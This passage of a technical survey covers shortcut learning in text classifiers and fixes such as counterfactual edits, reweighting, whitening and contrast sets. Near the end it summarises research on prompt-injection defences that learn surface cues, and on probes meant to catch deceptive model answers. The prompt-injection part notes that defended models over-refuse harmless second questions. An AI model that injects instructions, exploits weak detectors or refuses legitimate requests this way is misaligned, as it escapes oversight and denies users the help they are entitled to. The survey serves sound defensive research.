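- At the dataset level, about half the accounts under each label kept their original tweets and the other half got rewritten ones.
- At the model level, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of tweets to make the representations of both versions share as much information as possible.

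The table gives accuracy on the reversed test sets when sentiment was the shortcut.

| Dataset | No shortcut in training | Shortcut, no remedy | Text level | Dataset level | Model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4% | 28.7% | 59.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| Twibot-20 | 68.2% | 5.1% | 22.9% | 28.8% | 41.5% |

Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 56% across their experiments, but relative figures are hard to interpret when the starting accuracy is low. On Twibot-20, the model-level method improved accuracy by 715%, yet the classifier was still wrong more than half the time. When the shortcut was the values that users expressed, the dataset-level and model-level methods slightly reduced accuracy on Cresci-2015.

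Rewriting is also risky for this task because a human's tweet becomes partly machine-written when a language model rewrites it, which is close to what the classifier should detect. Zheng and colleagues found that the rewrites stayed very similar to the originals, but this does not show that the labels are still correct.

### Alternatives that need no new text

A developer who can't generate good edits can change the training procedure. Reweighting makes examples with rare combinations of label and cue count more in training. *Last-layer retraining* uses held-out examples to train a new final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a label, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This can work because a network that relies on a shortcut has often also learned the intended property but gives it too little weight.

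Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining had seemed to help even with unbalanced held-out data. They found that the gain came mainly because the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. When both sets had the same balance, retraining did not help.

One variant, automatic feature reweighting, needs no labels for the cue. It multiplies each held-out example's loss by a weight proportional to

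exp(−γ × probability the first classifier gave the correct label)

after adjusting for the size of each class. With γ = 4, an example that received a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one that received 0.9. Examples where the shortcut fails tend to get low probabilities, so the weights balance the groups indirectly. They also favour mislabelled examples, which get low probabilities for a different reason.

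*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes rescaling the activations used by probes. Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours features that vary a lot because they need only small weights to affect the answer. This is closely related to the Redwood finding that probes follow the feature that shifts the activations more. Whitening removes the correlations between directions in the activations and gives every direction the same variance, and it can be done without knowing what the cue is.

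Holstege and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the cue had five times the scale of the intended property and matched the label in 90% of examples. After whitening, their formula for large datasets gives the property a weight of about 0.97 and the cue a weight of about 0.02, adjusted for its scale. The two weights become equal as the cue's agreement with the label approaches 100%. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of a larger signal, but it does not make the probe favor the intended property when the cue predicts the label equally well.

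These methods all depend on examples that break the correlation. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes that some combinations of cue and label may be absent from the training data. In that case, the developer needs new texts. If every combination does occur, last-layer retraining is worth trying first, because it takes little computation and shows whether the pairs add anything.

### Editing at prediction time

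Edits can also correct a classifier after training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a second model rewrite each incoming text once for every value of a known cue. The classifier labels all the versions, and a weighted average gives the final prediction:

f(x) = Σ w(s) × M(x edited to have cue value s)

M is the probability that the classifier gives the positive label, and the weights w(s) sum to 1. If the weights are fixed and the edits are accurate, the result doesn't depend on which cue value the original text had.

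The theory makes several other assumptions. The training data must include every combination of cue and label. Among texts with the same label, the cue must be unrelated to the content that expresses the intended property. Only the link between cue and label may differ between training and use, and the classifier's probabilities must match the training data. Changing the cue then shifts the classifier's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant:

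λ(s) = log [ P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) ]

Suppose 90% of harmful training requests were formal and 90% of harmless ones were casual. The constants are then +2.2 for formal and −2.2 for casual. A request whose content alone implies a 30% chance of harm scores 79% in its formal version and 5% in its casual version. The equal-weight average of the two scores is 42%, whichever version the user wrote.

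This average is too high, but it still ranks requests correctly by risk because the same shifts apply to all of them. Recovering the 30% requires weighting each version by the probability of its tone given the content in the training data, here 0.34 for formal and 0.66 for casual. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, uses the estimated weights only if three tests on unlabelled data support them, and equal weights otherwise. The tests check whether the cue changes predictions enough to matter, whether one version nearly always gets most of the weight, and whether the weights fit the classifier's predictions.

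The study tested six language models on two tasks. In one, the models graded solutions to maths problems, and the cue was a user's opinion at the end of the text, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals in biographies, and the cue was gender. In the training data, one value of each cue went with a particular label 95% of the time, and the test data reversed the pattern. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

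| Method | Maths, fine-tuned on all text | Occupation, all text | Maths, fine-tuned on labels only | Occupation, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

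The method also raised the AUC of models that had not been fine-tuned, from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations.

These tasks suit the method well. The opinion is a separate sentence that a simple rule can replace, and the paralegal biographies in the test set are only those that the editing model could successfully rewrite for both genders. A tone that runs through a whole message would be harder to change cleanly. The number of versions also rises quickly with more cues, since two cues with three values each require nine versions of every text. The method is most useful when a developer knows the cue but cannot retrain the classifier.

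### Contrast sets and pair consistency

After training, the developer needs tests that a model cannot pass by using the shortcut. One such test is a *contrast set*, a set of test examples that someone has edited slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each task well edited the examples, usually spending one to three minutes on each, without checking which edits caused a model to make mistakes.

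On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews. Its *pair consistency*, the share of pairs in which it classified both reviews correctly, was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read.

Johnson and Marasović (2023) show in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that accuracy limits the possible range of consistency. If A is the accuracy over all the texts in the pairs, consistency must be between 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and A. An accuracy of 90% on these texts therefore guarantees a consistency of at least 80%. Consistency can be much lower than that only if the 90% was measured on an ordinary test set.

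Suppose a guard classifier labels 900 of 1,000 ordinary test requests correctly, or 90%. People then edit 200 of those requests to reverse the label while keeping the topic and tone. These counts are invented:

| | Edited request right | Edited request wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 74 | 106 |
| **Original wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The classifier is right on 180 of the 200 originals, still 90%, but on only 82 of the edited requests. It gets both members right in 74 of the 200 pairs, a pair consistency of 37%. In another 114 pairs (57%), it gets exactly one member right, which with two labels means it gave both members the same label despite the change in intent. A classifier that used only features shared by both members would score 50% on the individual texts and zero on consistency. Random guessing would give a consistency of 25%.

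As Gardner and colleagues point out, contrast sets can reveal a fault in a classifier but cannot prove that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit of a text.

### Worst-group accuracy

Low consistency does not identify the cue, since the members of a pair share many features. To test a particular cue, the developer can divide the ordinary test set by cue and label. In the invented example, the 1,000 requests might divide like this:

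| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 441 of 450 right (98%) | 20 of 50 right (40%) |
| **Harmless** | 15 of 50 right (30%) | 424 of 450 right (94%) |

Overall accuracy is still 90%, but accuracy on formal harmless requests, the worst group, is 30%. This suggests that the classifier treats formality as a sign of harm. Changing only the tone of a request, as in *UNMASK*, could confirm this.

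Small groups make this measure unreliable. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The lowest score among many groups will also be too low on average, because it partly reflects bad luck. A developer should add test examples to the rare groups before comparing two classifiers.

### A test from another source

If the same generator writes the training pairs and the contrast set, a classifier may pass the test by recognising that generator's edits. At least one contrast set should therefore come from people or an unrelated model, and another test should contain ordinary texts collected elsewhere.

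In the sexism experiments in *SALAD*, training on human-written pairs raised accuracy by 43 points on edited posts from the same collection but by only 2 points on a separate collection. The classifier may have learned the editors' habits, or the shortcut may have mattered less in the separate collection.

The combination of results helps to locate the fault:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
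|---|---|---|
| High ordinary accuracy, low consistency, same label for both members | The classifier still follows features that the members share | Add pairs, especially where the suspected cue is strongest |
| High consistency on the generator's pairs, low on human-written ones | It recognises the generator's style or typical edits | Have one model write both members, and use several models across pairs |
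| High consistency, but one weak group | Training has too few texts with that label and cue | Add pairs with that cue |
| High consistency on human-written pairs, low accuracy on another source | The pairs express the property in too few ways, or the new source defines the labels differently | Check a sample of labels, then add more varied pairs |
| Both members wrong in many pairs | The labels are wrong or follow a different definition | Have people relabel those pairs |
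| Slightly lower ordinary accuracy, gains on the other tests | The classifier no longer benefits from the cue | Keep the new classifier if the cue is unreliable in use |

The developer should repeat the tests on several training runs, because retraining on the same data can change which feature a classifier follows.

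## When counterfactual data leaves shortcuts open or adds new ones

On natural language inference, training on counterfactual pairs has often failed to improve accuracy on text from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets: Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited SNLI examples, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, the first two sets gave about the same accuracy, and both beat the 1,700 originals. Adding the edits therefore helped, but only about as much as adding the same number of ordinary examples.

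The edits hurt performance on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase adds a negation but never changes the correct label. The classifier trained on pairs did worse on this test than either of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as much data.

Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. The paired set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. A minimal edit repeats most of its original, so the classifier learns less about the rest of the language from each added text.

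Two classifiers can be equally accurate on MNLI but rely on shortcuts to different degrees. Crowd workers wrote MNLI in much the same way as SNLI, and it contains some of the same cues, so a classifier that stops using those cues can lose accuracy on both. The negation result is harder to explain this way.

### Whether an edit costs less than a new example

If a pair teaches no more than two ordinary texts, it can still be worth making if edits are cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers edited about 4,000 questions to produce a set of 17,000, usually trying to reverse the answer. If a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs r units, and each group consists of one original and c − 1 edits, then C groups cost

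(1 + (c − 1)r) × C

Suppose the budget is 1,500 units, a new question costs 1 unit, and each group has one new question and three edits of it. If an edit costs a third of a unit, a group costs 2 units and the budget covers 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the budget covers 375 groups, or 1,500 questions.

RoBERTa benefited from edited questions when they cost at most 60% as much as new ones. At equal cost, the two were about equally useful. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but the $0.60 price they used for a new one was their guess at a typical rate.

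In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed 19 professional annotators who wrote inference examples either from scratch or by editing text already in the answer box. Both methods took three to four minutes per prompt. The edited datasets had weaker links between words and labels, but pretraining on them did not help with other language tasks any more than pretraining on the dataset written from scratch.

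The cost ratio probably depends on the task, so the two studies do not really contradict each other. Changing a few words in a short question takes less work than turning a Wikipedia sentence into three hypotheses. When a language model writes the data, an edit and a new text each take about one request, so price matters less than what the classifier learns from the edits.

### Edits that change only part of the property

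Joshi and He attribute the mixed results to *incomplete edits*. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the numbers are the same in the original and edited hypotheses. Numbers then predict the label no better than an unchanged surface cue does, so training on these pairs does not push a classifier to use them.

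The linear model with ideal edits can represent this if the intended property has two features instead of one:

r₁ = √a · y + e₁

r₂ = √(1 − a) · y + e₂

s = y + e₃

The number a is the share of the property's signal that the edits change, and the other symbols mean the same as before. An incomplete edit changes r₁ but leaves r₂ and s alone, so least squares gives both of them a weight of zero, as it did for s with ideal edits. The whole classifier is

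√a / (1 + a) · r₁

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares this classifier with one trained on the originals alone. It uses test data in which the cue is unrelated to the label, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the score of a classifier trained on ideal edits. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits at all if

a < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767

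Edits that change less than about three quarters of the signal would therefore be worse than none.

The stated assumptions seem to imply a lower threshold. Solving the least-squares equations gives an error of 1/6 without edits and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, which are equal at a = 1/2. Comparing accuracy gives the same threshold. A classifier that uses only r₁ is right with probability Φ(√a), while the classifier trained without edits is right 76% of the time on such data. With incomplete edits, accuracy is 69% at a = 0.25, 76% at a = 0.5, and 84% at a = 1. The argument holds with either threshold, but edits that cover most of the signal are less risky than the published figure suggests.

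Incomplete edits also help when the cue reverses. If s points to the wrong label at deployment, the classifier trained without edits falls to 50% accuracy, while the one trained on edits with a = 0.25 stays at 69%.

### One kind of edit at a time

Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits into six kinds and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single kind. They compared this with training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. Each column of the table shows results on one kind of edit.

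| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertion | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

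A classifier trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negations, while one trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3% on negations. In 11 of the 15 tests on a type of edit missing from training, the paired data did worse than ordinary examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others.

The same experiment on BoolQ gave a different result. Training with one kind of edit beat ordinary training in 10 of the 12 tests on other kinds. The edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training questions, because training on edits alone had not worked at all. The ordinary questions may have kept the model using the other features, which is a reason to add pairs to ordinary data rather than replace it.

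Collecting more edits of the same sort did not solve the problem. On MNLI, models trained on counterfactual SNLI pairs beat those trained on ordinary examples only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Ordinary examples kept adding new ways to express the relation between two sentences, while workers seem to have kept making the same few changes. On BoolQ, adding more edited questions lowered the score on questions from another dataset.

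Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored about the same on MNLI after training on pairs (60.2%) as after training on ordinary examples (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with pairs (70.0%) than without them (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from features that appear in only a few ordinary examples, so its performance suffers more when the pairs make those features look irrelevant.

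### When the edit becomes the cue

A counterfactual pair balances everything the editor leaves unchanged across its two labels, but not the words the editor adds. Crowd workers often created contradictions by adding "not" or "no". Contradictions were already the largest class among SNLI hypotheses that contain a negation, and the edits increased their share.

Joshi and He tested the effect on examples that contain negation but no contradiction. Training on counterfactual pairs instead of ordinary data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on the same "and false is not true" test, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on natural MNLI examples of this kind. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. RoBERTa scored below 10% on the HANS examples where words overlap without entailment, with or without the pairs.

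This happened even though the same edits had made the label harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. Testing with a surface-only classifier can therefore show that the data improved overall even when one cue got worse, so the words that the edits added are worth tabulating.

Editing does not have to produce this bias. In one of Bowman and colleagues' protocols, annotators edited the same sentence once for each of the three labels, and the strong association between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. The annotators also got regular feedback telling them to avoid systematic patterns, which may have helped as much as the protocol itself.

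Joshi and He recommend using more varied edits. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added kinds of edit one at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with each addition, and training on the full mixture gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary examples. They propose having a language model fill gaps in different parts of the text, with people labelling the results, or changing the training method to limit reliance on the edited features.

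### Whether language models write more varied edits

Language models can produce more varied edits than crowd workers, but a simple request may not be enough to get them. Dixit and colleagues found that GPT-3 relied heavily on negation when used by itself, and less when they gave it words from a retrieved text. The table shows their results on sentiment, where they added about 1,700 edited reviews to the IMDb training set.

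| Added to the training reviews | Tweets | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits, no retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieved words | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

Although about 40% of the edits made with retrieved words had wrong labels, they did better than human edits on all three outside sources. Human edits did better only on the human-edited reviews. Adding the same number of ordinary Amazon reviews instead of edits lowered accuracy on film-review sentences to 73.2%. A drop that large from 1,700 additional reviews is surprising and may have another cause, but counterfactual pairs have generally done better on sentiment than on inference.

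The retrieval method also matters. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with one that matches texts by shared words, accuracy on HANS fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, below the 68.2% they got without any edits. Text chosen for its shared words may have strengthened the word-overlap shortcut.

In a small experiment on 200 MNLI examples, human workers who saw retrieved sentences also wrote edits that differed more from the originals. Dixit and colleagues treat this as greater diversity, but their measure compares each edit with its own original, so it cannot distinguish varied edits from larger ones.

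Chen and colleagues' filtered GPT-3 edits were more varied than human edits, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on self-BLEU, a measure of repeated word sequences on which lower scores mean more variety. But people were more reliable when the target label was contradiction, correctly converting 86% of entailments, compared with 79% for GPT-3. Chen and colleagues suspect that people succeeded by using tricks such as negation, which make the label certain but leave a cue behind. A filter that accepts only the clearest label changes could have the same side effect.

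Some prompts deliberately restrict the edits. Bae and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to change words from the parts of speech that mattered most to an existing classifier, and for natural language inference they produced only entailments and contradictions. Targeting those parts of speech keeps the edits small, but the new classifier then learns from changes to features the old one already used.

### Human and model edits on harmful language

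The most direct comparison of editors is *People Make Better Edits* (2023), which covers a task where a single word rarely determines the label. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech, using edits from people, Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (an open model from Google) and ChatGPT. They kept the training sets the same size and tested the classifiers on several outside datasets.

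Human edits gave the best results on hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits gave the best results on sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Many of the weaker models' edits did not change the label. For example, Flan-T5 replaced "more" with "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which left the sentence just as sexist.

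Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits for each combination of model and task. ChatGPT had left the label unchanged in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Since edits made up half the hate speech training set, about a fifth of the training labels may have been wrong. The classifier still did better on outside data than one trained without edits, so pairs can be useful even when some labels are wrong. Sen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people have to check the labels.

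ChatGPT also made larger edits than people did. On sexism, it changed 11.6 words per text, compared with about 2.4 for people. It rewrote a post about not liking female engineering teachers to say that the writer had no preference for female or male ones, which removed the dislike along with the sexism. Larger edits are more likely to change the label, but they also change more of the text's surface features.

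The direction of the edits creates two cues in these data. People had rewritten sexist posts as harmless ones but never the reverse, and Sen and colleagues followed this pattern for every editor. All the edited posts are non-sexist, so a source signature could reveal the label. The hate speech edits went in both directions, but editors often made a harmless post hateful by adding the name of a group. Sen and colleagues warn that this strengthens the link between group names and hate, and could make a classifier flag harmless posts that mention those groups.

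### Newer models and narrower tests

Recent studies use better generators, but most of them do not test whether new shortcuts have appeared. The procedure in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* is designed to prevent the negation problem. It first scores every two-word phrase w for each label l:

log(number of examples with w and l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

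The phrase "nobody is" ranks first for contradiction, since it occurs in 1,784 SNLI contradictions and almost never with another label. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise of such examples to change the label. The hypothesis stays the same, so the phrase appears equally often with the old label and the new one. Two judge models must both accept each edit.

Half of each round's training data came from these pairs and half from a fresh random sample of SNLI, to keep the classifier from forgetting the ordinary task. Pair consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The 468 test pairs were made by the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted the same sort of phrases, so the gain does not show how the classifier handles other cues or edits by other writers.

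The pairs also balance only two of the three labels, because the procedure turns contradictions into entailments but never into neutral examples. Within the pairs, a classifier can no longer use "nobody is" to tell contradiction from entailment, but it can still use the phrase to rule out neutral. Editing each premise once for every other label would fix this, but would require a second edit per example.

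Counterfactual pairs in only one language can also help less in other languages. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports that adding counterfactuals in several languages worked better than adding English ones alone, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

Nearly all of these results come from small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used counterfactual data to fine-tune large language models. If better pretraining continues to reduce the benefit, as it did between BERT and RoBERTa, these results may overstate how much counterfactual pairs help larger classifiers.

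### Whether synthetic data strengthens an existing shortcut

A language model that writes training data may pass on its own shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, using ordinary synthetic examples rather than counterfactual pairs. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B to classify MNLI examples and another to write them. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 generated examples and tested it on HANS. They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS.

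This clearly happened for only one of six starting points, a classifier first trained on 20,000 MNLI examples. Accuracy on HANS also fell for the classifier first trained on all of MNLI, but not steadily as more synthetic data was added. In most settings, further training on real MNLI examples led to higher accuracy on HANS than training on synthetic ones, though the gap was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected.

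Their counts help to explain the result. The generator made it more common for a hypothesis to use only words from the premise, but this cue became only slightly more predictive of entailment. Such full overlap occurred in 1.6% of the real entailments and 3.9% of the synthetic ones, but it also became more common under the other labels. Entailments made up about 90% of the real examples with full overlap and 92% of the synthetic ones.

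As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. Accuracy on the HANS examples where the overlap rule fails then dropped towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore teach the shortcut if its labels correlate with overlap, which a developer can check by counting how many examples with each label have full overlap.

The experiment covers one cue and one fairly old model, and Zhang and Pavlick do not claim that the result holds for others. Counterfactual edits also carry a different risk from freely generated examples, because the way a generator reverses a label can become a cue.

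### Cues that partly matter

Some cues are useful but not decisive. For example, a rating of "8/10" in a film review is good evidence of the writer's opinion if the rest of the review is lukewarm, but a classifier should not label a scathing review positive because of the rating. Making the classifier ignore ratings altogether would discard useful evidence.

In an early approach, Wang and Culotta (2020, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*) trained a second classifier to separate genuine sentiment words from spurious ones such as "Spielberg". A rating does not fit well into either group.

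Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimate how much a cue should count. They define its effect as the average change in the correct label when the cue appears and the rest of the text stays the same. The simplest estimate comes from training a classifier g, switching the cue on and off in each text, and averaging the change in its output. But if g uses the cue as a shortcut, this estimate is too high. They therefore add a correction based on the classifier's errors:

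effect = average[g(text with cue) − g(text without cue)] + average[α × (label − g(text))]

The weight α is positive for texts with the cue and negative for texts without it. Its magnitude is largest when the presence or absence of the cue is unexpected given the rest of the text. In a study of toxic comments, a comment containing "kill" got a high weight if nothing else in it was violent. Such comments are the most useful for estimating the effect of the word itself.

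The correction lowered BERT's estimate of the effect of ratings in IMDb reviews from 72 to 53 percentage points. Bansal and Sharma then added a copy of each training text with the cue switched, and were more likely to switch the label too when the estimated effect was larger. The table compares this with other treatments of the rating.

| Treatment of the rating | Overall accuracy | Average over four groups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
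|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Rating deleted | 78.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| Switched copies, effect set to zero | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |
| Switched copies, estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |

Deleting the rating lowered overall accuracy by 10 points. Part of that drop comes from losing useful evidence, and part from losing the spurious correlation, which also holds in the test reviews. Using the estimated effect kept overall accuracy high, but setting the effect to zero kept it equally high and gave better results on the rare groups. For "kill" in toxic comments, the estimated effect was better on both measures, by less than a point. The case for keeping some reliance on such cues is therefore stronger than the case for this method.

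A single average is also a crude target, because a rating matters much more in some reviews than in others. Counterfactual pairs can teach the classifier when the rating matters. For example, a developer could write a lukewarm review once with "8/10" and once with "3/10" and label the two versions differently, then add both ratings to a scathing review and label both versions negative.

An estimated effect can also reflect prejudice in the labels. In the toxic comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by 22 percentage points, while "guys" had almost no effect. Training a classifier to match the estimate for "gay" would preserve the annotators' bias, so a developer should set that effect to zero regardless of the estimate.

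### Failures, symptoms and remedies

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edits change only some features that express the property | High accuracy on the kinds of edit used in training, low accuracy on others | Request several kinds of edit, count each kind, and keep ordinary examples in the training set |
| The words used to reverse the label become a cue | Added words such as "not" occur mostly under one label | Use the same words under every label, or edit a different part of the input |
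| The pairs repeat too much text | The same number of ordinary examples does as well on another source | Use more originals with fewer edits of each |
| The edit does not change the label | People who see only the edited text often choose the old label | Check labels independently and discard or relabel the failures |
| The edits go in one direction | Edited texts all have the same label | Edit examples from every class and match the origin of both texts |
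| The generator favours a known shortcut | The cue predicts the label better in the generated data than in the original data | Balance the cue across labels before training |
| The edits add a cue nobody expected | Good results on the generator's own pairs, poor results on human-written ones | Repeat the cue search on the finished dataset, for example with the procedure by Ravuru and Srivastava |
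| The cue partly matters | Deleting it makes some texts impossible to label | Include pairs where the cue decides the label and pairs where it does not |

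## What happened in guard classifiers, lie detectors and reward models

Developers also train classifiers to judge language models, including guard classifiers, lie detectors (which predict whether a model is lying) and reward models (which score the quality of an answer). They construct much of the training data for all three, partly because natural examples of the behaviour they want to detect are rare. The way they construct an example has often revealed its label.

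### Refusals in guard training data

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train guards that judge answers. They counted how often refusals to harmful prompts were labeled "harmful".

| | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful prompts | 21,286 | 43,074 |
| Refusals among them | 10,651 | 19,750 |
| Refusals labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

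In WildGuardMix, a rule that labels every refusal harmless makes no mistakes on half of the answers to harmful prompts. In GR-Train, the same rule mislabels 114 refusals, or 0.26% of the answers to harmful prompts. But an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content, so refusal wording does not determine whether the answer is harmful.

The imbalance probably arises because developers often get harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without it. This also correlates the label with the model that wrote the answer, so a guard could learn to recognize traits of the source model as well as refusals.

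A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 harmless answers written by the language model Gemma 2 27B. They include plain refusals and answers that offer other help, explain the possible harm or move the conversation to a safer topic. Two guards trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it relied much less on refusal wording than guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train.

The added answers reduce the share of refusals in the harmless class, so a guard has to learn other signs of a harmless answer. The training data still lacks harmful answers with refusal wording. Pairs of answers with the same refusal wording, one harmful and one harmless, would directly break the correlation between that wording and the harmless label. The guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the 5,200 answers.

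Feng and colleagues switched off a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with the shortcut, without changing the data. This removed about 79% of the errors the shortcut caused on two benchmarks, and changed the guards' F1 scores for recognising genuine refusals by at most about 2%.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for a language model in a user's message or in a document the model processes. Developers can fine-tune the model to reject these instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign. The attacks in the training data for this kind of defence are mostly explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, and they often come late in the prompt.

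The researchers built harmless prompts that varied one feature at a time to find out which cues the defended models had learned. To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused the first and second questions when both came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
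|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama 3 answered 60% of the first questions correctly but only 5% of the second. A benchmark with one question per prompt would hardly show this problem.

Position is a somewhat relevant cue, since an injected instruction is an additional request that usually follows a legitimate one. Whether the model should answer a second question depends on who wrote it, but the defended models refused to answer second questions even when nothing in the prompt suggested an attack.

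Wording had a similar effect. Adding one term common in attack data, such as "override", to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding a technical term of similar length did not. Defended models also lost up to 40% of their accuracy on subjects missing from the defence's training data. This drop is weaker evidence of a topic shortcut, because the defended Llama 3 also wrote shorter answers with less reasoning, which could lower accuracy on any hard question.

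The study identified these biases but did not test whether changes to the training data would fix them. The obvious change is to add harmless prompts that contain several requests and the vocabulary of attacks, and to vary where the attacks appear. HaloGuard's developers did something similar by applying the same disguises to harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

### Lie detectors trained on instructions

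Many lie detectors are probes on the activations of the model that gives the answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied in detail a common way to train them, which uses pairs of instructions. One prompt in each pair begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other begins "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The researchers supply the same answer after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the...", and ignore its last five tokens (words or parts of words). The probe is trained to predict which prompt came before the answer.

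The two answers are identical and only the instruction differs, so the pair does not contrast a lie with a true statement. The probe learns whatever the instruction changes in the activations, which might be an intention to deceive, a character's manner, or a trace of the word "deceptive".

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On a larger model, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the same result would occur if each probe detected only the instruction it was trained on.

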